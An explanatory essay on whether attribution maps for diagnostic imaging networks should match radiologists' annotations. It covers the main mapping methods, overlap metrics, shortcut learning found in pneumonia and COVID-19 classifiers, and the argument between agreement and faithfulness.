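# Should explanation maps for diagnostic AI match radiologists' annotations?

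## How attribution maps are made and compared with radiologists' annotations

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, heatmap or explanation map, scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to a neural network's output. Developers of networks that analyse medical images often show the map with the result, as a patch of warm colour on the scan, so that a doctor can see which part of the image contributed to it. Radiologists annotate the same images by outlining a finding, drawing a box round it or putting a point on it. Researchers disagree about whether the map should match these annotations.

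Suppose a patient is screened for lung cancer with a computed tomography (CT) scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image of the chest. The scan shows a nodule, a small round growth, in the right lung, and the radiologist outlines it. A network given the same scan predicts a high risk of cancer, but its attribution map is blank over the nodule and bright at the left edge of the chest. Some researchers would consider this a failed explanation, and perhaps a failed network. Others hold that a map should show whatever the network used. If the network used the edge of the chest, they would say, a map that highlighted the nodule would have misled the doctor.

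*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) examined Sybil, a network that predicts lung-cancer risk from one CT scan, by replacing regions of scans with synthetic tissue and running the network again. In one benign case, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes outside the patient's body. In another case, the patient had cancer and the network correctly predicted a high risk, but the nodules together contributed almost nothing to that prediction.

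### What the network takes in and puts out

An image classifier takes in a grid of brightness values, which is two-dimensional for an ordinary X-ray and three-dimensional for a CT scan. It outputs a probability for each class that the developers chose, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", or a risk for each coming year. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design, a stack of layers between input and output. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, sets every negative response to zero and, in some layers, keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The last layers combine the feature maps into the class probabilities.

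Developers train the filters by feeding in images whose right answer they know. A loss function measures how far the output is from that answer, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to adjust each filter to reduce the gap. Zeiler and Fergus did this with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, each labelled only with its class name. A lung-cancer network can similarly learn from labels that record only whether a patient later had cancer. Because these labels don't include a location, training strengthens any pattern that separates the two groups of scans, whether it comes from a nodule, the lung around it or the hospital's equipment. Most classifiers are trained without locations, but some developers add them. Sobieski and colleagues note that Sybil's developers trained its attention mechanism, which weights regions of the scan, to match experts' outlines.

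### Three ways of making a map

Occlusion makes an attribution map without access to the inside of the network. The tester runs the image through the network and notes the output, then covers one small patch with a grey square, runs the image again and records how far the output has fallen. The tester repeats this with the square in every position, and the recorded falls, laid out over the image, form the map. If covering a patch lowers a cancer score from 0.90 to 0.50, that patch gets a value of 0.40, and a patch gets 0 if covering it doesn't change the score.

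Zeiler and Fergus used the technique to find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings, much the same question people now have about cancer models. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of that breed, and when the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They also found that strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what its output depends on. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the upper layers responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel.

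Nothing in a real lung looks like the grey square, so the score may drop simply because the training data contained no such images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the same problem with tests that scramble pixels. Occlusion is also slow, since each position of the square requires another run of the network.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built the method on the last layer that still has a spatial layout, reasoning that the feature maps there respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and roughly preserve their locations.

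1. Run the image forward and take the score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map, which gives one weight for each map:

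$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and set negative totals to zero (the operation ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.6 and −0.3. In a cell where their values are 2 and 3, the total is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the cell is highlighted. Where the values are 1 and 4, the total is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which is set to 0.

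Because of that last step, the map leaves out tissue that lowered the cancer score, even though the network used it. The map is also coarse. In the networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues give a size, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the image. On an image 224 pixels across, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is larger than a small nodule.

Integrated gradients addresses a weakness of the plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. When a network's prediction is already confident, a tiny change may not affect the output at all. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to the input, even though the output is 1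 and depends only on that input.

Their remedy is to collect gradients along a route. It begins at a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs they use an all-black image, on which the network's score is close to zero. The image then fades in by steps from black to the real image $x$, and at each step the computer takes the gradient for every pixel. The score of pixel $i$ is its average gradient along the route, multiplied by how far its brightness moved:

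$$\mathrm{IntegratedGrads}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0, the black image, to 1, the real one. In the single-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores of all the pixels always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property they call completeness. If a network's output is 0.90 for a scan and 0.05 for the black image, the pixel scores sum to 0.85. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

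*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black baseline image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, and that pixels near zero can never show up on the map because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is almost zero for them. Air-filled lung is dark on a CT scan. If the software stores air as a value near zero, integrated gradients with a black baseline would leave abnormally dark tissue, as in emphysema, blank on the map even if the network relied heavily on it.

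The three methods measure different things, so their maps can differ for the same network and image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that both methods rank the regions in the same order of importance and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. They read the result as favourable, since an older method, guided backpropagation, reached only 0.168. But 0.254 is still low, so maps from two standard methods differ considerably in which parts of a picture they mark as important, even before they are compared with a radiologist's annotations.

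### From the radiologist's mark to a score

Annotations differ in how much they record. An outline traced through the slices of a scan gives a nodule's shape, a box gives its extent, and a point gives only its position. Sobieski and colleagues had precise annotations by expert radiologists for 243 scans from an internal collection. For LUNA25, a set of 4,069 scans, they had coordinates, and they built a sphere around each point to represent the nodule. A spiky nodule, or one flattened against the lining of the lung, does not fill a sphere, so a map that followed its true edge would lose points when compared with the sphere. The annotation also doesn't show whether the nodule is cancer. In LUNA25, biopsies established this for the malignant nodules, and two years of stability did so for the benign ones.

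Before anyone can compare a map with an annotation, the map needs a border. Its scores shade off gradually, so the tester picks a threshold and keeps the pixels above it. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to locate objects, they set the threshold at 15% of the map's maximum. The commonest way to score the overlap is then intersection over union (IoU), the area that map and annotation share divided by the area that either of them covers:

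$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M \cup A|}$$

If an annotation $A$ has 12 pixels and a map $M$ has 20, with 8 in common, together they cover 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 pixels, so the IoU is 8/24, or 0.33. The IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Raising the threshold until the same map shrinks to 10 pixels, 7 of them inside the annotation, changes the IoU to 7/15, or 0.47, even though the network and the method that made the map stay the same. Coarse maps can score low even when they are well placed. If a nodule measures 8 by 8 pixels and Grad-CAM highlights exactly the one 16-by-16 block that contains it, the IoU is 64/256, or 0.25. Lung nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the volume of the lungs, according to earlier work cited by Sobieski and colleagues.

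The pointing game avoids both difficulties by using only the brightest point on the map. If that point falls inside the annotation, the map scores a hit; otherwise it scores a miss. The final score is the number of hits divided by the number of images tested. The 20-pixel map above would score a hit if its peak lay among the 8 shared pixels, even if the other 12 pixels highlighted a rib. Selvaraju and colleagues thought the game was also too lenient because it never penalises a map for highlighting an object that is absent. In their version, a map also earns a hit by staying below a threshold when the network proposes an object that the image does not contain. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this version, against 60.30% for a rival method.

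Scores of this kind are popular well beyond medicine. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a count from a review of explainable AI (XAI) by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 compared its explanations with human knowledge of what they should contain, more than used any other criterion in the review.

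### Agreement and faithfulness

IoU and the pointing game compare the map with the annotation without using the network, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the map accurately describes the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on networks that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that researchers do harm by conflating the two. Agreement, the overlap of a map with an annotation, is the part of plausibility that a computer can score.

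An explanation can seem right to people without reflecting how a model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from reasons people wrote, then writes reasons for a network's decisions. Its sentences will sound right, but nothing makes them reflect how the network decided. One could easily build the equivalent for a chest scan by replacing a classifier's attribution map with the output of a separate nodule-finding program. The display would mark the nodule almost every time, whatever the classifier did.

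Changing the image and running the network again can reveal that a map matches the annotation but is unfaithful to the network. Suppose a network gives a scan a score of 0.90, and the map highlights exactly the pixels that the radiologist annotated as a lesion, so the IoU is 1. Painting ordinary lung tissue over the lesion lowers the score by only 0.02, to 0.88. Restoring the lesion and hiding a corner that the map left blank lowers the score by 0.60, to 0.30. The map is badly unfaithful despite its perfect agreement with the annotation, because the score depends far more on the corner than on the lesion. Controlled changes like these are called interventions. Deletion and insertion tests apply the same idea to a whole map by removing or restoring pixels in order of their attribution scores.

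Reading the numbers this way assumes that the regions act independently, and often they will not. If the network needs two regions together, it is unclear how to divide the credit between them, even if we know the function completely. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of that to the smaller input. A method from game theory, which switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages the results, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Jacovi and Goldberg reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They argue that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, and that researchers should measure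 faithfulness by degree.

With that proviso, a map can be more or less faithful and can match the annotation or not, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for a scan with one annotated nodule.

| | Map matches the annotation | Map does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | The network used the nodule, and the map shows the nodule. | The network used something else, such as an electrode, and the map shows that. |
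| **Unfaithful map** | The network used something else, but the map shows the nodule. | The network used the nodule, but the map shows some other region. |

IoU measures whether the map falls on the nodule (the columns), but not whether the network used the nodule (the rows). A doctor who sees a map on the nodule can't tell from it whether the network is sound or relies on electrodes that the map fails to show. If the map is off the nodule, it may accurately show that the network used something irrelevant, or it may misrepresent a sensible network. In the bottom right-hand cell, the network may also have used one irrelevant region while the map shows another. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, illustrates the same ambiguity with a pair of heatmaps. A viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion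 in only one of its four cases, where the map looks right and both the network and the map are sound. Nauta and colleagues report the same warning from several earlier papers.

The bottom left-hand cell is the dangerous one in a clinic, because nothing on the screen gives anyone a reason to look again. Only empirical testing can show how often real maps fall into this cell, and even a high agreement score is not evidence either way.

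### Detectors and classifiers

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing detector outputs with explanation maps. A nodule detector shows the location of each suspected nodule on a scan with a box or a mark. A box on healthy lung is an error, and comparison with radiologists' annotations is the proper way to count such errors. Faithfulness is not in question because the box is the detector's output, not an explanation of it.

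A classifier or risk model outputs one or more numbers. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* explains that Sybil outputs six, which are the cumulative risks of lung cancer for each of the six years after the scan. Any attribution map is an addition to these numbers. It can highlight a nodule when the predicted risk is wrong, or highlight somewhere else when the risk is right.

Other models fall in between. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* describes a model by Venkadesh and colleagues that takes small crops around nodules and estimates the risk that each nodule is malignant. A person or another program has already located the nodule before this model runs. Because each crop contains little else, the model's maps will usually overlap the nodule, so little can be concluded from a high IoU.

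Grad-CAM shows how locating an object can be confused with explaining a classifier's output, since the paper uses its maps for both. In a contest for locating objects in photographs, which measured agreement with annotations, 56.51% of the boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps for the network's first guess were wrong, compared with 61.12% for maps from plain gradients. The paper also checks the maps against occlusion, in an attempt to test whether they are faithful to the network. A hospital that wants a classifier's map to direct radiologists to a nodule is using the map as a detector, so agreement with radiologists' annotations is the right test. The map should then be judged against programs built to find nodules.

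A risk model's maps can also be less accurate than its risk scores on the same patients. Lee, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, ran Sybil on scans of 18,057 people from one check-up facility. For cancer within a year, the model reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning roughly that it ranked a person who developed cancer above one who did not 91% of the time. *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* (Yee) reproduces a successful case, in which the model's attention map centres on a 1.5 cm nodule that later proved to be cancer. But according to Hall (2025), in *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?*, Lee and colleagues reported difficulty localising tumours with the maps, especially cancers not yet visible on the scan. A radiologist can mark the site of such a cancer only after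 a later scan has shown where the tumour grew.

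## The case for requiring maps to match radiologists' annotations

Supporters of a matching requirement argue first that doctors need to be able to check a network's output before acting on it. Suppose a network gives a chest scan a high cancer risk and the map highlights a nodule. The radiologist can measure the nodule, look for the ragged edge that often goes with malignancy, compare it with last year's scan, and then agree with the network or overrule it. If the map highlights a patch of ordinary muscle instead, the radiologist has nothing to examine and can only take the risk score on trust or ignore it.

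Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) make this argument for medical devices in general in *Evaluating Explainability*. They write that an explanation lets doctors compare the reasoning behind an output with their own clinical judgement, and that an explanation at odds with the human view may offer little insight even if it accurately reflects how the network works. Anyone who thinks faithfulness to the network is enough will reject the second claim.

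A physician expects a finding of COVID-19 on an X-ray to rest on patterns that reflect the disease, but a network might instead pick up signs that the patient is elderly and raise the probability because older patients have the disease more often. Alex DeGrave, who co-led an audit of COVID-19 networks, gave this example in an article by his department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). He conceded that the inference is "not wrong per se", but the doctor doesn't expect it and can't see it. A doctor who has already allowed for the patient's age would then count age twice. Whether matching maps help doctors catch errors is a separate empirical question, which reader studies test by having doctors read scans with and without the maps.

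Supporters also point out that maps have helped expose faulty networks by highlighting places where no radiologist would look for the disease. Two studies, from 2018 and 2020, made this argument persuasive.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model trained at one hospital would work at another. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both together, and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

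The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The higher figure exaggerated how well it could recognise pneumonia, because recognising the hospital also helped. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on one hospital at a time, where recognising the hospital can't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

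To test this explanation, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
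| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates differed, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the hospital. The pattern is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

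The study's maps came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Its maps were especially bright in the corners of the image and over a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The maps show that a pneumonia network could have used the token, but not that one did. The evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on the hospital comes from the experiment with unequal rates, which didn't require maps.

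A network could meet the matching requirement while recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 cells and found that, on average, any one of about 36 cells was enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspected subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process or compress images. Such differences can appear in the lungs as well as the corners, so a network could recognise the hospital from the same pixels that a radiologist would mark as pneumonia.

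### COVID-19 networks that used markers and positioning

Maps had a larger part in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that these teams often took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. In those datasets, any difference between the sources, however trivial, predicted the disease perfectly.

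DeGrave and colleagues recreated this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. For comparison, they built a second dataset that they expected to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain. They report that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance when tested on images from new hospitals.

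The team then made maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that replaces the single black baseline with many real X-rays, in this case from patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges or the outline of the heart. The map for one positive X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm, and the map for another was brightest in the bottom corners. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't routinely use any of these features to assess COVID-19.

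A map can be unfaithful, so DeGrave and colleagues checked the suspicious regions by editing the images. They swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% for the negative image and fell from over 99.9% to about 98.7% for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect than the markers. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

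This is good evidence that the networks used the markers and the patient's position. The maps suggested where to edit, and a reader who expected to see lungs highlighted would have been right to worry. But the external test had already shown that something was wrong. Joseph Janizek, the other lead author, also told the Allen School that a network can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. His warning favours checking maps systematically before a hospital adopts a network, rather than relying on each doctor to notice an odd map.

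Both teams trained the same 2017 network design on datasets with severe and identifiable flaws, so their results can't show how often current products use shortcuts. Even in 2021, DeGrave thought clinical use of the COVID-19 networks was "rare or nonexistent". Researchers have since built tools to find such flaws in the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image contrast and sharpness could separate positive from negative cases in one widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcuts as a major reason a review a year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models.

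### Lesions as the established evidence

Supporters argue that hospitals need maps even if external validation caught both faults, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. That network could do well on archived X-rays from every hospital. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated and have no tube yet. A map that highlighted the tube rather than the air would reveal the problem.

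DeGrave and colleagues similarly found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those they were trained on. Some of the performance that remained in external testing might therefore also have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that external testing alone may not be enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

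Recognising a chest tube as a shortcut requires knowing what pneumothorax is. That knowledge comes from outside the training data, from decades of comparing images with biopsies, operations and patient outcomes. On this view, annotations are the most practical way to bring it into a test. An ECG electrode, unlike a nodule, is not established evidence of possible lung cancer, so a network's reliance on it should require justification. Some developers go further and use attribution supervision, which penalises a network during training when its map falls outside the annotation.

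The argument supports treating a match as necessary but not as sufficient. In Bassi and Attux's *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), the maps highlighted areas that radiologists had indicated as potentially important for COVID-19, but the experiments still revealed bias from the dataset.

### A framework that includes agreement

The framework by Lago and colleagues turns the position into a procedure. All four authors work at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but in the journal version of *Evaluating Explainability* they state that the article gives their own views and not the agency's policy. They propose testing an explanation method on four criteria, in this order:

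1. Consistency: the map should stay much the same after a small change to the image, such as added noise or a slight rotation.
2. Plausibility, or agreement: the map should match the lesion or other evidence that experts recognise.
3. Fidelity, or faithfulness: the map should reflect what the network used.
4. Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

A method that fails any of the first three doesn't go on to the fourth, which requires an expensive study with medical professionals. Agreement is therefore required to reach the fourth, but a high agreement score can't make up for poor faithfulness. Lago and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image because the classifier used it. The map's low agreement score correctly indicates that the classifier is flawed.

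Lago and colleagues' worked example uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion. Because the images are synthetic, the exact position of each lesion is known without a radiologist marking it. The detection network was trained on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested on lesions with a radius of 5 mm to make the task harder. They produced maps with two methods and measured how well the maps overlapped the lesions using intersection over union (IoU). Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network one at a time and records the effect, produced maps that overlapped the lesions better than those from Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps.

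The example shows that the scoring is workable, but the requirement is easy to defend for a lesion detector. The example doesn't settle whether the same requirement should apply to a risk model such as Sybil, which may base its predictions on tissue around a nodule or on a lung with no nodule.

Lago and colleagues allow for some evidence outside the lesion. They suggest several levels of ground truth, of which the annotated lesion is the most direct and the surrounding anatomy is another. Eye-tracking could show which nearby areas radiologists examine when they judge a lesion. A map could then get credit for highlighting lung tissue pulled in towards a nodule, even though that tissue lies outside the outline. But this would cover only places where radiologists already look, so highlighting a signal that none of them recognises would still count against the map.

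### What a requirement would have to specify

A regulator or hospital that wanted to enforce agreement would need a pass mark. Lago and colleagues don't set one and say that each application must define and justify its own. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on metrics for evaluating explanations. A single IoU pass mark for all uses would be arbitrary. A pass mark of 0.5, for instance, would reject many well-placed Grad-CAM maps of small nodules just because they are coarse.

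The test should fit the fault it is meant to catch. Requiring most of the map to lie inside the lungs may be enough to find a network that relies on left-right markers. If the map is supposed to direct a radiologist to one nodule among several, the test has to be stricter, and the overlap between two radiologists who mark the same scan is a reasonable target. The CheXlocalize benchmark of chest X-rays uses this kind of human comparison. The rule should also limit the number of complete misses, because an average can hide them. If 95 maps have an IoU of 0.6 and five have an IoU of 0, the average is still 0.57.

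Radiologists differ over where a lesion ends and sometimes over whether there is one, so a network could pass against one hospital's annotations and fail against another's. Zech and colleagues note that radiologists may also have different thresholds for mentioning a possible diagnosis in a report. Supporters can answer that several radiologists should mark each scan, and that the test should accept any region a reasonable share of them marked. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) similarly recommends structured panels of experts to judge whether explanations fit established knowledge of disease. Disagreement over a nodule's edge matters little when the map highlights the patient's shoulder, but it matters much more for faint or diffuse disease, where the annotators may not agree on any clear region.

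Normal scans are the hardest problem, because they contain no lesion to match. If the annotation is empty, any map that highlights something has an IoU of 0, and a blank map has an undefined IoU (0 divided by 0). Lago and colleagues scored agreement only on the half of the mammograms that contained a lesion. In a population like the Indiana one, where about 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, the same approach would leave about 99% of the images unscored for that disease. A network could use a shortcut to classify all of those patients as healthy without failing the test.

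Supporters could ask for a different kind of match on normal scans. A radiologist has to look at the whole lung to call it clear, so a map spread across both lungs would be acceptable, but one concentrated on a marker or a corner of the image would not. Supporters could also adapt Selvaraju and colleagues' modified pointing game, which rewards a map for staying below a threshold when the proposed object is absent. Either rule would detect a network that classified scans as normal based on the hospital's marker, but not one that relied on image contrast across the lungs.

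Neither rule settles what to do when a scan looks normal but the patient is ill. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022) includes 38 chest X-rays from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 that the original radiologists had reported as normal. The network flagged 17 of them, while most of the radiologists in the study also found no signs of the disease. A strict matching rule would count any highlighted region in those 17 images as an error. Supporters could reply that a flag with no visible evidence should prompt another test rather than a diagnosis, since a doctor looking at the image can't tell whether the network detected an early infection or relied on a shortcut. That reply is fairly convincing for COVID-19, because a laboratory test is cheap and quick. It is weaker for lung cancer, because a risk model may flag a scan years before there is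 a nodule to biopsy.

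## The case for judging a map only by its faithfulness to the model

The opposing view is that annotations are the wrong standard for a map, however carefully radiologists make them. Its supporters agree that a network should rely on real signs of disease. But they want to use maps to find out whether it does, and a map can't help with that if someone chose it for giving the expected answer. Their argument has four steps:

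1. An attribution map is a claim about a network, namely that some regions of the scan contributed to the output and others did not.
2. Whether the claim is true depends on what the network did with the scan.
3. A radiologist's annotation records where the disease is. The radiologist drew it without reference to the network, and it would be the same for a different network or for none.
4. Comparing the map with the annotation therefore can't establish whether the claim is true.

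*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) emphasizes the third step most. It argues that human prior knowledge is independent of the model, so scores based on that knowledge provide no useful information about how the model works.

The conclusion holds only if we know nothing else about the network. If we already knew that a network relied on nodules, a map that missed them would be wrong, and comparing it with the annotation would reveal the error. People who score maps against annotations usually assume they have this kind of knowledge. In its online guide to evaluation methods, DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes the central assumption as the belief that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended evidence. That assumption is unsafe, because the COVID-19 networks were accurate but relied on shortcuts.

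### The dilemma for agreement scores

Suppose a lung-cancer network bases a high risk score on an ECG electrode, as Sybil partly did in one benign case. The scan also contains a nodule, which the radiologist has outlined. A developer tries two mapping methods. One highlights the electrode and gets an IoU of 0 with the outline, while the other highlights the nodule and gets 0.6. If the developer chooses the higher-scoring method, the doctor will see a reassuring highlight on the nodule while the network still uses the electrode.

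If the network had used the nodule, the method with the higher score would have been the better one. But the developer would need to know the network was sound before relying on the score, and finding that out is one of the main reasons for making a map.

Supporters of matching, including Lago and colleagues, can reply that the IoU of 0 was useful because it should have alerted the developer to the electrode. They are right if the developer already knows that the method is faithful, because a low score is then evidence of a problem with the network. But a developer who uses the score to choose between methods will treat a low score as a fault in the map and reject the faithful method. Lago and colleagues' worked example ranks two methods by overlap. The risk was small in their case because the network was a lesion detector, and their framework also tests faithfulness separately.

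In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) liken scoring maps by their agreement with radiologists' annotations to rewarding auditors for favourable reports. A company may legitimately try to earn a better report, but an auditor whose job is to produce good reports no longer protects anyone. Asking people to rate maps can create a similar bias. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who worry that raters favour simple maps that fit their expectations over maps from methods that follow the network more closely.

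There is some evidence that flattering explanations can mislead people. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, explanations that hid the unfair features of a model for bail decisions increased law students' trust in it.

### Six reasons for valuing agreement

The most detailed critique of agreement scores is Jin, Li and Hamarneh's *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* Its central concern came from a study with neurosurgeons. One doctor said he was satisfied with a map and could trust the network's prediction, but the researchers noticed that the prediction was wrong.

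They were criticising the most popular criterion in Nauta and colleagues' review. They put the count at 68 of the 181 papers, although Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh later give it as 62. The critique assumes that maps are already reasonably faithful, so it is meant to apply even when nobody is choosing an unfaithful map for its score. Jin, Li and Hamarneh answer six common reasons for valuing agreement:

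1. Matching maps are easier to understand. They accept that a match helps but deny that it is necessary. In their example, a network correctly identifies a bee in a photograph. One heatmap has an agreement score of 0.4, and a viewer can't tell whether it highlights the bee's legs or the flowers. Another scores 0.9 and more clearly highlights the legs. When the researchers add the words "legs, flower" to the first heatmap, it still scores 0.4, but the viewer now knows that the network used the flowers as well.
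2. Matching maps make the network more transparent. Transparency depends on faithfulness, they reply, and for any given map, the degree of overlap with the annotation gives no further information about its faithfulness.
3. Matching maps make the system more trustworthy. They distinguish trust in one prediction from trust in the whole system. A convincing map increases the first even when the prediction is wrong, and a doctor who discovers such an error may lose the second. They also offer a proof that maps can't help a doctor and a network outperform both working alone if the maps are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions.
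4. People judge each other's explanations by whether they sound reasonable. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that people and networks reach decisions differently. A classifier should be right about the patient, but a map should be right about the classifier. They compare map-making methods to telescopes and MRI scanners, which should show what is there.
5. A matching map shows that the network has learned the features experts use. They point out that the score depends on both the network and the map-making method. If developers retrain the network and keep the method, a higher score may mean that the network has improved. If they keep the network and change the method, the network has learned nothing new.
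6. A matching map suggests that the prediction is correct. Nothing in the way developers make maps guarantees this. In the team's earlier tests on two medical-imaging tasks, agreement did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions.

The fifth answer shows why both sides can seem right. Supporters of matching who want networks to use lesions are asking for a better network, and an agreement score can measure progress towards that. But a company can raise the score by the same amount without changing the network, by switching to a method whose maps match the annotations more closely.

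Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a "misleading explanation". They don't count an odd-looking explanation of a correct prediction as misleading, because it may reveal a bias or new knowledge. To test whether selecting for agreement produces more misleading explanations, they compared 16 map-making methods on networks that graded brain tumours from MRI scans, using 370 test cases (74 scans run through five networks). The methods whose maps agreed better with the outlined tumours also produced more misleading explanations.

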